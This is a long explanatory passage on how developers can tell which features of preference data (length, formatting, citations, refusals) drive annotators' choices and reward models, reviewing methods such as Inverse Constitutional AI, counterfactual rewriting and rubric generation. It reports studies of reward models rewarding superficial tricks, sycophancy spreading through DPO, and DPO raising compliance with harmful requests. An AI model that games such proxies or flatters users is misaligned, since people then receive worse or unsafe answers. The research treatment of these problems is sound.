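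They also studied two groups of PRISM annotators from different regions. One group liked Mistral-7b more than other annotators did, and its constitution raised agreement from 58% to 77%, mostly by favouring concise answers. But the researchers had selected 30 pairs in which this group chose Mistral-7b's response, so any consistent feature of that model's responses would predict the label. Conciseness may describe how Mistral-7b writes rather than why the group liked it. For the other group, they used 80 pairs in which annotators had rejected Llama-2-7b's response, and the constitution raised agreement only from 57% to 61%.

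### Does the model just supply its own reasons?

A language model is trained on a lot of text about what makes a good answer, so it can explain almost any choice by calling the chosen response clearer or more helpful. It might suggest the same principles whatever the annotators wanted. The LLM judge has similar preferences from its own training, and may follow them when a principle is vague. On AlpacaEval's original labels, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators 73% of the time without a constitution and 68% with one, so the 68% is no evidence that the principles explain the choices.

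Findeis and colleagues tested another judge that bears on this objection. It made up principles for each pair without seeing any labels. With GPT-4o, it matched 69% of the original labels, about the same as the constitution, but only 30% of the flipped labels, where the constitution matched 66%. So the constitution must have contained information from the labels. These were held-out pairs, so the method hadn't simply memorised the answers.

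This only partly answers the objection. Flipping reverses every preference, so the judge may score well just by picking the worse response. Reversing the default judge's answers would have matched 72% of the flipped labels, which is better than the constitution did. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few contrary principles may bring out an "opposite persona", which reverses the model's choices even on pairs the principles don't cover. If so, a high score doesn't confirm the individual principles. The arbitrary tastes are harder to explain this way, since picking the worse response wouldn't help the judge match an annotator's preference for lemon ice cream.

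The useful test on a real dataset compares the constitution's agreement score with those of the default judge and a judge that invents its own principles, all on the same held-out pairs. If the constitution scores no higher than the other two, its principles may still be true, but the score isn't evidence for them.

### Why different principles fit equally well

As with length and citations in the regression, two principles are hard to tell apart when the features they favour usually occur together. If the longer response almost always has more examples, "select the longer response" and "select the response with more examples" will match nearly the same labels. Two lists of principles can also predict the same number of labels correctly while being right about different pairs.

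Findeis and colleagues ran their method six times on AlpacaEval's original labels, with a different random sample of pairs each time. The list of principles with the highest agreement (72%) favoured redundant information, detailed context and practical examples, while the one with the lowest (63%) favoured a neutral tone, correct spelling and consistent formatting. On 65 test pairs, the difference is only six pairs. Three of the six lists favoured verbose or redundant responses. As with autoencoder features, the principles that recur deserve more weight.

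Even then, the wording may mislead. Findeis and colleagues used two prompts in the first step. In one, they told the model that the annotators were looking for bad responses and asked for a bad quality that explains each choice. They did this to get a wider range of principles, but it can turn "more detailed" into "overly verbose". On Chatbot Arena, the judge applied "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" to 97% of pairs, though surely fewer contained an overly long answer. The judge had instructions to answer even when unsure, so it probably picked the longer response. That principle matched 57.1% of the labels where it applied, while "is more concise and structured" matched 42.9%, almost exactly the reverse, so both are probably measuring length.

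### Single traits and ways of combining them

A later tool reports each trait separately instead of putting several into one list. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measure how strongly a dataset favours a trait with

strength = κ × relevance.

Relevance is the share of pairs to which the trait applies. Cohen's kappa (κ) is agreement beyond chance, which here is (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5. Multiplying the two gives the principle's strength. For principle A, the strength is 0.43 × 0.70 = 0.30, and for B, it is 0.87 × 0.15 = 0.13. These strengths are the earlier net scores divided by 100, so the ranking is the same, but we can also compare them across datasets of different sizes.

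On 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, the strongest traits were structured formatting (0.17), verbosity (0.16) and factual correctness (0.11). Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which response was more correct, so the last figure partly reflects what looked correct to Gemini. The tool also compared different kinds of annotators on the MultiPref dataset, where each pair has labels from two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo:

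| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30–0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22–0.23 | 0.25–0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal | 0.10–0.11 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.17 |

*Feedback Forensics* suggests that non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo may follow simpler rules than experts. They may instead have the same priorities as experts but choose more consistently, which would also increase the strength of every trait. The tool can find new traits using the Inverse Constitutional AI steps, but these experiments mostly used a preset list. The experiments also measured each trait separately, so verbosity and formatting can both get credit for the same choices.

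A list of principles also needs a rule for combining them, as Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. Suppose A and its near-copy C favour one response and B favours the other. A majority vote would choose the response favoured by A and C. Adding up the weights would choose B's, because 2.64 is more than 0.92 + 0.92, even with the near-copy counted in full. An LLM judge could choose either. When Clifford and colleagues used the same principles with an LLM judge and a majority vote, the two agreed on only 73% of pairs. Refining the principles raised this to 78%, and simple, transparent ways of combining them then matched the LLM judge's accuracy of 66%. A developer who publishes a constitution should therefore also publish the rule for combining its principles.

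### Principles compared with autoencoder features

An autoencoder finds recurring differences between responses before a language model names them, while Inverse Constitutional AI uses a language model to generate explanations from the start. Movva and colleagues compared the two by taking each method's top ten features on each of five datasets. They counted how many significantly predicted the labels in a regression that also included length and the method's other features. The count was 43 of 50 for the autoencoder and 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. When they put both methods' features into the same regression, the counts fell to 34 and 21.

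Both methods kept many significant features in the joint regression, so they seem to find partly different things. The principles tended to be general, such as directly answering the question with specifics. They did not cover the preferences for formatting and for unsafe responses on Chatbot Arena, or the dislike of sustainability advice on Community Alignment. The principles did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, where they had 8 significant features in the joint regression to the autoencoder's 4.

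The ranking rule may explain some of these gaps. In the autoencoder analysis of Chatbot Arena, refusals changed the win rate by 31 points but appeared in only 16% of pairs, for a net score of about 5 per 100 pairs, so a weaker principle that applies to more pairs could outrank the one about refusals. Formatting changed the win rate by 19 points and appeared in 45% of pairs, for a net score of about 9, so the ranking rule is less likely to explain why formatting is missing. The model may never have generated a formatting principle, or step 3 may have dropped it.

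Movva and colleagues designed one of the two methods they compared, and counting significant features doesn't show which method predicts choices better. They also checked the autoencoder's features against reasons that annotators had written for 5,000 pairs in Community Alignment. An LLM judge found that at least one active feature matched the annotator's reason in 60% of pairs. For randomly chosen inactive features the figure was 33%, so about a third of the reasons were vague enough to match a feature by chance. Principles could be checked against annotators' reasons in the same way.

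### Letting people correct the reasons

In *From Weights to Words* (July 2026), Wojtowicz and colleagues have a language model give reasons for choosing each option in a pair, without telling it what anyone chose. The model then condenses all the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as emotional depth in films, and compares options on each dimension. A Bradley–Terry model turns those comparisons into scores, and a regression finds the direction in embedding space that best predicts the scores on each dimension.

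If φ(a) is an option's embedding and v_k is the direction for dimension k, the difference between options a and b on that dimension is

u_k = v_k · (φ(a) − φ(b)).

A person's choices then determine a weight for each dimension. With 10 dimensions, this means estimating 10 weights. Using the embedding directly would mean estimating 4,096, one for each of its numbers, and 20 choices are far too few for that. The model's priors still limit which reasons are available.

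Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in two pre-registered experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. In one, 450 people judged moral dilemmas, and in the other, 449 chose films. Each person made 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw the reasons the model had inferred and could keep or remove each one. Others could correct them on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love".

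| Change in accuracy on held-out choices (percentage points) | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding feedback: keep or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding feedback: five-level scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All of these were statistically significant improvements except the −0.7. But random directions are easy to beat, and compared with the same number of PCA directions, the named dimensions did better on dilemmas and about equally well on films. The gains from feedback also depend on settings that the researchers tuned after the experiments. The settings used during the experiments gave less favourable results.

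In the film experiment, participants who kept or removed reasons rated the resulting summary of their tastes 1.07 points higher on a six-point scale than one without their feedback, although it predicted their choices no more accurately. This fits the earlier experiment in which people defended responses they hadn't chosen. Asking annotators whether a reason sounds right is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it predicts their next choices.

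Wojtowicz and colleagues examined the dimensions for chatbot responses but didn't test them with people. The 15 dimensions, which included conciseness, structure and emotional resonance, captured only 6% of the variation between responses. That is 14% of what the same number of PCA directions could capture, compared with 47% to 58% for dilemmas, films and wines. The dimensions may miss things people care about, or most of the variation between responses may not matter to them. Determining which explanation is right requires data on people's choices.

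## Testing whether a feature explains the choice

The developer has to check a candidate feature whether it came from a list, an autoencoder or a language model's suggestions. For example, saying that citations "explain" the choices could mean that citations predict the labels, that they caused annotators to choose as they did, or that a model trained on the labels will learn to cite more. Each claim needs its own test, because one can be true when the others are false.

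Suppose annotators judge only accuracy, on a web page that strips out bold text. One response in each pair comes from a strong model, which wins 70% of the time because it is more accurate. The strong model also uses bold in 80% of its responses, accurate or not, while the weak model uses it in 20%. Only the strong model's response has bold in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs, and only the weak model's has it in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. When exactly one response has bold, that response wins

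(0.64 × 70% + 0.04 × 30%) / (0.64 + 0.04) = 68%

of the time. Bold text can't have caused any of these choices, because nobody saw it. But if the stored responses keep the bold markers, DPO will probably teach the policy to use them, since it makes the whole text of the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a real case of this kind, in which DPO pairs that seemed neutral passed on sycophancy because of which models had written the responses. The paper suggests taking the chosen and rejected responses from models that are about equally sycophantic. Its evidence is fairly narrow. The trained models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, the models and their training data came from two model families, and the only test of sycophancy was a conversation about factual multiple-choice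 questions.

A feature can strongly affect which response annotators choose but have little effect on training because it is rare. For example, annotators might reject every response that insults the user, but if only 5 pairs in 100,000 contain an insult, training may barely change how often the model insults people.

### Predicting the labels

To test whether a feature predicts choices, a developer finds the feature using some of the pairs and checks it on the rest. A random split isn't always enough, because if one annotator made 500 choices, some will land on each side and that person's quirks will look like a general preference. Where possible, each annotator's choices should stay on one side of the split, and all the pairs for each prompt should also stay together.

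*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates a strict version of this test. A language model reads examples without their labels and writes each candidate pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for whether a response has more than five list items. A pattern must predict a label in one part of the data, after a correction for the number of patterns tested, and again in a separate part not used in the first test.

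The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false findings among the features it keeps. The stricter Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false finding. Both use p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the feature had no effect. Suppose a developer tests ten features and the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.019, with the others above 0.05. Bonferroni compares each one with 0.05 / 10 = 0.005 and keeps two features. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the smallest with 0.005, the next with 0.010, then 0.015 and 0.020, and keeps all four. Benjamini–Hochberg is the more sensible choice for a first search, when missing a real feature is worse than checking a false one.

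Repeating the test on new data removes most of the remaining coincidences. Of 1,000 features with no relation to the label, only about one will be significant at the 5% level in both halves of a dataset and have an effect in the same direction in each. This check is much stricter than requiring only the same direction.

Ravuru and Srivastava ran their search on RewardBench 2, a set of chosen and rejected responses for testing reward models. In its safety section, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, meaning that the odds of one label were 161 times as high when the pattern was present. In the Focus section, the strongest patterns mostly concerned length and formatting and predicted rejection. In the section on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed. These results only show which patterns predict the label. They don't support Ravuru and Srivastava's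 claim that the maths section rewards a teacherly opening over correctness, because the researchers didn't test any reward model on these data or change any of the responses.

Controls help rule out particular alternative explanations. For example, Movva and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena's users tended to vote against responses that avoided sexual content, by 14 percentage points. This might have reflected the dislike of refusals that the researchers had already found, so they adjusted for the refusal feature and, separately, removed the 8.8% of pairs in which either response explicitly refused. The effect remained both times, so refusals can't fully explain it.

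Accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor way to detect bad labels. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels in a reward model's training data, the model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and it was still above 61% when he swapped 30%. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses was more sensitive. It halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, so it is worth tracking as well as accuracy.

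### Comparing features with annotators' reasons

Movva and colleagues checked features against annotators' written explanations. At least one active feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of pairs, compared with 33.3% for random inactive features. If a third of explanations would match almost any set of features, then (60.4 − 33.3) / (100 − 33.3), or about 41%, of the rest had a real match. Every feature matched at least 32 of the 5,000 explanations.

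This is encouraging, but random inactive features are an easy comparison to beat. An active feature describes a way the two responses differ, and so does nearly any explanation of a choice between them, whether or not that difference mattered to the annotator. A harder comparison would use features that are active on the same pair but don't predict labels across the dataset.

The three outside researchers who judged whether 47 features were clear also rated how helpful each feature was. The typical rating was "helpful" for 41 of them, meaning that the feature helped the researcher understand what people prefer and seemed worth exploring further. These ratings don't show that the features influenced anyone's choice.

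Annotators may not know what influenced them either. Wu describes an experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people to compare four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. Instead, they pointed to differences that didn't exist. Movva and colleagues cite this work to explain why a real feature might fail to match an annotator's explanation. A false feature might also match, because the annotator and the language model that named the feature could both find the same reason plausible.

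### Rewriting a response to change one feature

To find out whether a feature caused a choice, someone has to change the feature and see whether the choice changes. This is called counterfactual rewriting. For the onion question, a developer could remove the citation from response A, keep everything else the same, and ask new annotators to compare the edited version with response B.

Suppose the developer does this for many pairs, and the cited responses win 70% of the time while the edited versions win 62%. The estimated effect of the citations is then 8 percentage points. With 200 judgments of each version, the margin of error on that difference is about 9 points, so the test would be inconclusive. With 500 of each, the margin is about 6 points, which is smaller than the difference. The edited pairs also help a regression separate the effects of features that usually occur together, such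 as length and citations.

Showing annotators the two versions of A side by side would be simpler, but the citation would then be the only difference, and they might react to it even if they would have ignored it in an ordinary comparison.

Researchers often give the rewrites to a reward model instead of asking people, because it is quicker and cheaper, but the result then applies only to that reward model. To check how much this matters, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues compared people's preferences with those of reward models and LLM judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). For structure, jargon and length, they took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena and produced pairs of answers that differed in one of these features. They did similar tests for vagueness and sycophancy.

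Reward models came closest to people on structure, where the measure of disagreement between them was about 15%. It was above 50% for jargon and vagueness. So if adding jargon raises a reward model's score, we can't assume that people like jargon. The model may have learned it as a proxy feature, just as DPO would learn the invisible bold text.

### When a rewrite changes too much

A language model that rewrites a response often changes more than its instructions ask for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, note that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever feature it is supposed to change. When they had a language model reverse the sentiment of responses from HH-RLHF and then reverse it again, the scores from a reward model didn't return to roughly where they started, a sign that the rewrites had changed more than sentiment.

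Their solution is to compare two rewrites with each other rather than with the original. Suppose a reward model gives an answer a score of 2.0. A language model adds a citation but also fixes the typos, and the score rises to 3.1. The developer then asks the language model to remove the citation from this version, and the score falls to 2.8. Both rewrites have clean spelling, so the citation is worth about 3.1 − 2.8 = 0.3. Comparing the first rewrite with the original would have given 1.1, most of which came from fixing the typos.

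Reber and colleagues prove that this gives the right average under two assumptions. The first is that accidental changes are equally likely whether the language model is adding or removing the feature. The second is that these changes affect the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. Typos probably meet the first assumption, but changes in length often don't. Adding a citation makes a response longer and removing it makes the response shorter, so the second rewrite can't cancel the effect of length. To control for length, a developer could compare the cited version with one that adds a sentence of the same length without a source.

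Adding a feature can also have a different effect from removing it. Adding a citation to an unsupported answer may make it much more convincing, while removing one from an already thorough answer may hardly matter. Reber and colleagues therefore estimate the two effects separately as well as together.

### Testing a reward model in both directions

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, use rewriting to test a language model's explanations of a reward model's scores:

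1. Take two responses that the reward model scores differently, and ask a language model (the explainer) what the higher-scored one does that the other doesn't.
2. Add that behaviour to the lower-scored response. Its score should rise.
3. Remove the behaviour from the higher-scored response. Its score should fall.
4. Use DPO to train the explainer to prefer explanations that passed both tests over those that didn't.

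Annotators play no part in these tests. Here are the results for one reward model, FsfairX, on 300 pairs that the explainer hadn't seen in training:

| Source of the explanations | Passed adding | Passed removing | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B, before step 4 | 45% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-4B, after step 4 | 65% | 59% | 48% |

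Across all three reward models and three explainers, 38% to 48% of explanations passed both tests after training. If rewriting moved scores up or down at random, and any movement in the right direction counted, 25% would pass both. So the explanations contain real information, but most fail, even though they usually sound reasonable. Some failures may be due to the rewrite rather than the explanation.

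Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the explanation is right either. For the prompt "Why can cattle fly?", the explainer generated the hypothesis that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that answer directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the lower-scored answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. But that answer had claimed that cattle have wings or can fly, so the new sentence made it more accurate as well as more direct. The other test moved the higher-scored answer's opening statement that cattle can't fly to a later sentence, without changing the facts. The score fell from 7.1 to 5.8, so the drop of 1.3 is probably a better estimate of the effect of directness than the rise of 2.7.

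To limit accidental changes, He and colleagues first have a language model find the exact words that show the behaviour, then tell the rewriter to edit only around them. On a small sample, GPT-4.1-mini rated the removals 9.2 out of 10 with this step and 8.4 without it.

Their examples also show why the features that raise a reward model's score can be poor guides to quality. One prompt asked for the solution to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is v = −1. Both responses were wrong. The higher-scored one worked through several steps and got 24, while the other gave 4 without any steps. Adding steps to the lower-scored response raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the higher-scored one lowered its score by 3.6. The reward model apparently gives higher scores to responses that show their working, even when the answer is wrong.

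He and colleagues then tried to correct such habits. From 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, they identified six superficial behaviours, including padding, polished language and repeating the user's own details back to them. They added these behaviours to responses that people had rejected, left the chosen responses alone, and trained three reward models on the new pairs. They also trained each model on the same amount of ordinary preference data for comparison. The table shows scores on RewardHackBench, a test of whether a reward model resists superficial tricks:

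| Reward model | Original | After ordinary data | After targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Training on ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. The targeted pairs made a bigger difference on JudgeBiasBench, another test of bias, where they beat ordinary data by 5.3 points for FsfairX and 4.4 for RM-Mistral-7B, but by only 0.3 for Skywork. General judging ability changed by less than 2 points. These results support the idea that at least some of the six behaviours had been influencing the scores, but He and colleagues trained on all six together, so we can't tell which mattered. They also relied partly on a language model to decide which behaviours were superficial. The rewriting tests couldn't show which were, because they only measure what raises the score.

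### Predicting what training will teach

Rewriting can show what a reward model has already learned, but a developer would rather know before training. Reading the data isn't a reliable way to find out. *From Data to Behavior* (2026), which covers training data in general, reports that neither leading language models nor human annotators could effectively spot the signals that lead to unintended behaviour.

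Bhalla and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoder features could do better. They used the Dolci preference pairs to predict which features DPO would make more or less common in Llama-3.1-8B's responses. They then ran DPO, gave the same Dolci prompts to the models from before and after training, and measured how much each feature had changed in the responses.

Bhalla and colleagues compared the predicted and observed changes using R², the share of the variation in the observed changes that the predictions account for. R² was 0.9 for the search that starts from response features and 0.58 for the one that starts from prompt types. In a straight-line fit, these values correspond to correlations of about 0.95 and 0.76. They suggest that the prompt-first search did worse because many of its prompt groups are too small to change the model noticeably.

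An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the test favoured the method. The prompts came from the same dataset as the training pairs, and the predictions and measurements both used the same kind of autoencoder features. The result doesn't show how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts, or behaviour the autoencoder doesn't represent.

The safety results are a useful check because they come from separate benchmarks. The model scored lower on safety after DPO, as the unsafe pairs found by the feature-first search had suggested. In one example, the model refused an unsafe request and redirected the user before DPO, but mostly complied afterward, adding disclaimers. Compliance with harmful requests also rose in three other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. But DPO reduced refusals of harmless requests too, so it seems to have made the models less likely to refuse in general.

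The prompt-first search correctly predicted increases in four narrower behaviours, including flattery in answers about physics. But an increase after training doesn't prove that the suspected pairs caused it. When Bhalla and colleagues filtered out examples of questionable fan fiction, DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They found a larger group of similar examples in the data for an earlier stage of training, which may have made the behaviour easy to strengthen indirectly.

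Different models can also learn different features from the same data. Ravuru and Srivastava trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They identified ten patterns that predicted the labels, then rewrote examples to remove each pattern while trying to keep the correct answer the same. In an audit of 100 rewrites, 94 had kept it. The edits showed that BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on one pattern that had an odds ratio of 10. These models were classifiers rather than reward models, but there is no reason to assume two reward models would learn the same features from the same pairs.

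The most direct test is a small training run with the model the developer plans to use. Repeating the run with shuffled labels helps, because Wu's reward models learned to score longer responses higher even when the labels contained no information. If a feature becomes more common in both runs, the annotators' preferences probably didn't cause the increase.

The right test depends on how a developer plans to use the feature. They need evidence from people to write a rubric meant to reflect what people want, and evidence from a trained model to warn about side effects.

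| Test | What it establishes | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs, with corrections and controls | The feature predicts the labels | The effect disappears on new pairs or after adjusting for another feature |
| Annotators' written reasons | The feature resembles what people say influenced them | It matches no more reasons than features unrelated to the labels |
| Rewritten responses, judged by people | The feature changes people's choices | The win rate stays the same |
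| Rewritten responses, scored by a reward model | The feature changes that model's scores | The score stays the same, or changes only when the rewrite alters something else |
| Responses from before and after training | The model learned the feature | The feature becomes no more common, or rises just as much with shuffled labels |

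## Writing and selecting rubric criteria from pairs

A feature that passes these tests still has to be reworded as a rubric criterion. A judge who scores one response at a time needs a statement that is true or false of that response alone. "The chosen answer cites its source" describes a difference between two responses, so it could be reworded as "The response cites a source for its main claim".

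Rewording the feature as a criterion involves decisions that the pairs don't settle. "Gives more detail" is a comparison, so a judge can't apply it to a single response, and a regression weight on length doesn't show how much detail is enough. For the onion question, a developer might write "The response explains why the gas irritates the eyes", which a judge can check. An invented reference would satisfy "Cites a source", so "Cites a real source that supports the claim" is closer to what people value, but the judge has to look up the source.

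The developer also has to decide which prompts a criterion applies to, since a citation suits a medical question but not a birthday poem. They can write a separate rubric for each prompt or use one set of criteria for all prompts. A shared set is easier to test but usually vaguer.

### Contrasting the two responses

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, had language models write a rubric for each prompt from its preference pair:

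1. GPT-4.1-Mini lists the prompt's explicit requirements, such as a word limit. These become "hard rules".
2. It reads both responses, knowing which one is the chosen response, and notes specific reasons why that response is better.
3. It turns each reason into a general quality, in a sentence that starts with "The response". It must leave out names, facts and anything else specific to the topic.
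4. An LLM judge compares the two responses using the rubric. If it picks the chosen one, the rubric stays in the dataset.

Step 4 is a label-consistency filter, a rule that keeps a criterion or rubric only if a judge using it reproduces the recorded choice.

Liu and colleagues used the surviving rubrics to train one 8-billion-parameter model to write a rubric from the prompt alone and another to judge pairs using that rubric. Together the two models averaged 70.1 across ten tests of picking the better response. The same base model scored 57.7 when it wrote rubrics and judged pairs without this training, and the best competing model of similar size scored 61.7.

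The researchers credit the contrast and the filter for the 12-point improvement. But the training data came from GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which scored 71.3 when they wrote rubrics and judged by themselves. The small models may therefore have improved mainly by imitating stronger ones.

Many of the labels didn't come from people either. For the science and medical prompts, the researchers sampled responses from several models and used two reward models to pick the best and worst. A rubric that explains such a pair therefore describes what those reward models score highly.

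One of the paper's examples shows how a factual marker can become a criterion. The prompt asked whether capturing carbon dioxide from the air is a significant financial venture, and requested a quotation from a recent source with its date. The rubric had ten criteria, including ones for the quotation and the date, but none for whether the source existed. The paper presents the example as evidence of robustness to "citation hallucinations", but an invented quotation with an invented date would satisfy the quotation and date criteria as written.

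### How a proxy passes the filter

Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg to get a hard yolk?" The chosen response recommends 11 minutes and adds three sentences about altitude, egg size and cooling. The rejected response is one sentence recommending 4 minutes. The annotator chose the first response because 4 minutes would leave the yolk runny. A language model looks at the pair and suggests that the chosen response "gives a better time" and "gives more detail", which become two criteria:

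- The response gives a time that produces a hard yolk.
- The response gives detailed guidance.

A judge using either criterion will pick the chosen response, so both pass the filter. The second passes only because the accurate response happened to be longer. If a policy later writes four detailed sentences recommending 4 minutes, that response will satisfy the second criterion, but a one-sentence answer with the right time won't.

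The second criterion would probably have been kept even if it had favoured the wrong response, because Liu and colleagues test each rubric as a whole. A judge who relies on the first criterion will reproduce the label whatever the second one requires.

Testing each criterion only on its own pair isn't enough, because the model proposed it after seeing that pair's label. Suppose annotators care only about accuracy, but accurate responses tend to be longer, so the chosen response is longer in 60 of 100 pairs. The model might propose "is thorough" for those 60 pairs and "is concise" for the other 40. Each criterion passes on the pairs it was written for, although the two contradict each other. If the developer tests both criteria on all 100 pairs, and the judge treats the longer response as more thorough and the shorter one as more concise, "is thorough" will match the label in 60 pairs and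 "is concise" in 40. This exposes the contradiction but doesn't show that length is a proxy for accuracy.

Some preference for length seems to have survived in OpenRubrics. OpenRubrics used its judge to label pairs for DPO, and the trained policy's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. With a correction for length, it rose only from 36.2% to 41.3%, so longer answers probably account for part of the gain. On another test, Arena-Hard, correcting for style hardly changed the trained policy's score.

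### Compressing many criteria into a few

The method called Auto-Rubric produces one shared rubric from very few pairs. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, describe it as follows:

1. A language model reads a pair and its label and proposes criteria that explain the choice.
2. A judge applies the criteria to the same pair. If it picks the wrong response, the model reads feedback on the failure and revises the criteria, up to ten times.
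3. After every ten pairs, the method adds the new criteria to the existing ones and selects a varied subset.
4. When new pairs stop adding variety, a language model organises the selected criteria under five headings.

On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, the process stopped after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria. The final rubric has five dimensions with four checks each.

Step 2 makes the label-consistency filter easier to pass. The first set of criteria reproduced the label for 86.1% of HelpSteer3 pairs, and revision raised this to 95.8%. But if the criteria were worthless and the judge guessed at random, the chance of reproducing the label at least once in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. The model also learns the correct ranking from the feedback, so it can keep changing its criteria until they reproduce the label, whether that label reflects a real preference or an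 annotator's misclick.

Step 3 converts each criterion to an embedding and measures the variety of a set R by its coding rate:

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|)).

Here E holds the embeddings, |R| is the number of criteria, I is the identity matrix and ε is a constant set to 0.5. The determinant grows with the volume that the embeddings span. For one criterion whose embedding has length 1, C is ½ log 5, or 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves C at 0.80, while adding a criterion whose embedding has length 1 and is perpendicular to the first raises it to ½ log 9, or 1.10. The method repeatedly adds whichever criterion raises C most.

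This removes near-copies, which were a problem when dataset-wide principles were ranked one at a time. But the formula doesn't use the labels, so it may favor a strange criterion that explained one pair over a common reason because the strange one adds more variety. It may also keep two criteria that both reward length if their wording is different enough.

Xie and colleagues then tested the five dimensions on held-out pairs, measuring the coverage, precision and contribution of each. Coverage is the share of pairs on which a judge using only that dimension prefers one response. Precision is how often that preference matches the label. Contribution is how many percentage points of accuracy the whole rubric loses without the dimension.

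| Dimension | Coverage | Precision | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy and consistency | 91.9% | 62.8% | 4.4 |
| Compliance with requirements | 85.9% | 59.2% | 3.7 |
| Clarity and structure | 97.9% | 65.1% | 7.1 |
| Comprehensive coverage | 97.2% | 65.9% | 4.8 |
| Narrative and context | 71.9% | 68.2% | 3.7 |

The model found criteria to "explain" 95.8% of the pairs it learned from, but no single dimension was right on more than about 68% of the held-out pairs where it favored one response. These are different tests, because one dimension contains less information than a full set of criteria written for one pair. But the held-out figures are a much better guide to how reliable each dimension is.

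The rubric did improve judges. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 75.6% to 82.3%. When parts of the method were removed, a random selection of criteria reached 79.1%, about half of the full improvement. Revising criteria without checking them against the label reached 82.0%, so the check added only 0.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. The check added 2.3 points on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle differences despite misleading style.

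The comparison with Inverse Constitutional AI was also close. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the two methods averaged 84.6% and 84.5% across four benchmarks. Auto-Rubric was 2.7 points ahead with Qwen3-32B and 1.0 point behind with Qwen3-14B. Xie and colleagues conclude that preferences are highly compressible, because 70 pairs were enough to beat some reward models trained on millions. However, their judges were already accurate without any rubric, so the pairs may mostly have led them to apply standards they had learned elsewhere.

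*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a related method for judging images, uses the same cycle of proposing, checking and revising. The paper describes the check against the label as only a "weak safeguard" against a model reinforcing its own errors.

### Profiling each response before comparing them

A model that must explain a choice in one step may fall back on general ideas about good writing. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *CDRRM* by adding a stage before the comparison. A large language model first profiles each response separately. It selects the relevant dimensions from a list that includes logical consistency and safety, judges the response on each, and supports each judgment with a passage from the response and the matching requirement in the prompt. A language model then compares the two profiles and writes a short rubric, which must pass a label-consistency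 filter.

The researchers used rubrics for 3,000 pairs to train a smaller model to write them. They then gave its rubrics to an untrained 8-billion-parameter judge and compared the results with simpler approaches:

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without a rubric | 79.7% | 74.7% | 74.9% | 76.4% |
| Rubrics written in one step | 86.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
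| Rubrics written from profiles | 90.4% | 86.1% | 80.8% | 85.8% |

Profiling made the biggest difference on RM-Bench, where one-step rubrics had barely helped.

Liu and colleagues call the differences in the profiles causal, but a quotation proves only that a difference exists. In the egg example, the model could quote all three extra sentences as evidence of detailed guidance even if the annotator cared only about the time. Finding the cause would require the rewriting tests described earlier.

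The rubric writer also learned with both responses in view, which makes its criteria specific but can make them fit the pair too closely. One prompt asked for an executive summary of a company's website. The chosen response was a short paragraph, while the rejected one had headings and lists and stopped mid-sentence. The rubric had hard rules requiring a complete summary and banning "unrequested structural elements", although the user hadn't mentioned headings. The completeness rule identifies a real defect, but the ban would also penalise a complete summary with useful headings, and we can't tell from this pair whether the annotator would have minded them.

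The same paper also found that rubrics often contain more criteria than they need. Most rubrics in existing datasets had at least seven. Deleting a few criteria at random from the training data and retraining a reward model lowered its accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points from 95.65%. A shorter rubric is easier for a person to check, but random deletion doesn't show which criteria matter.

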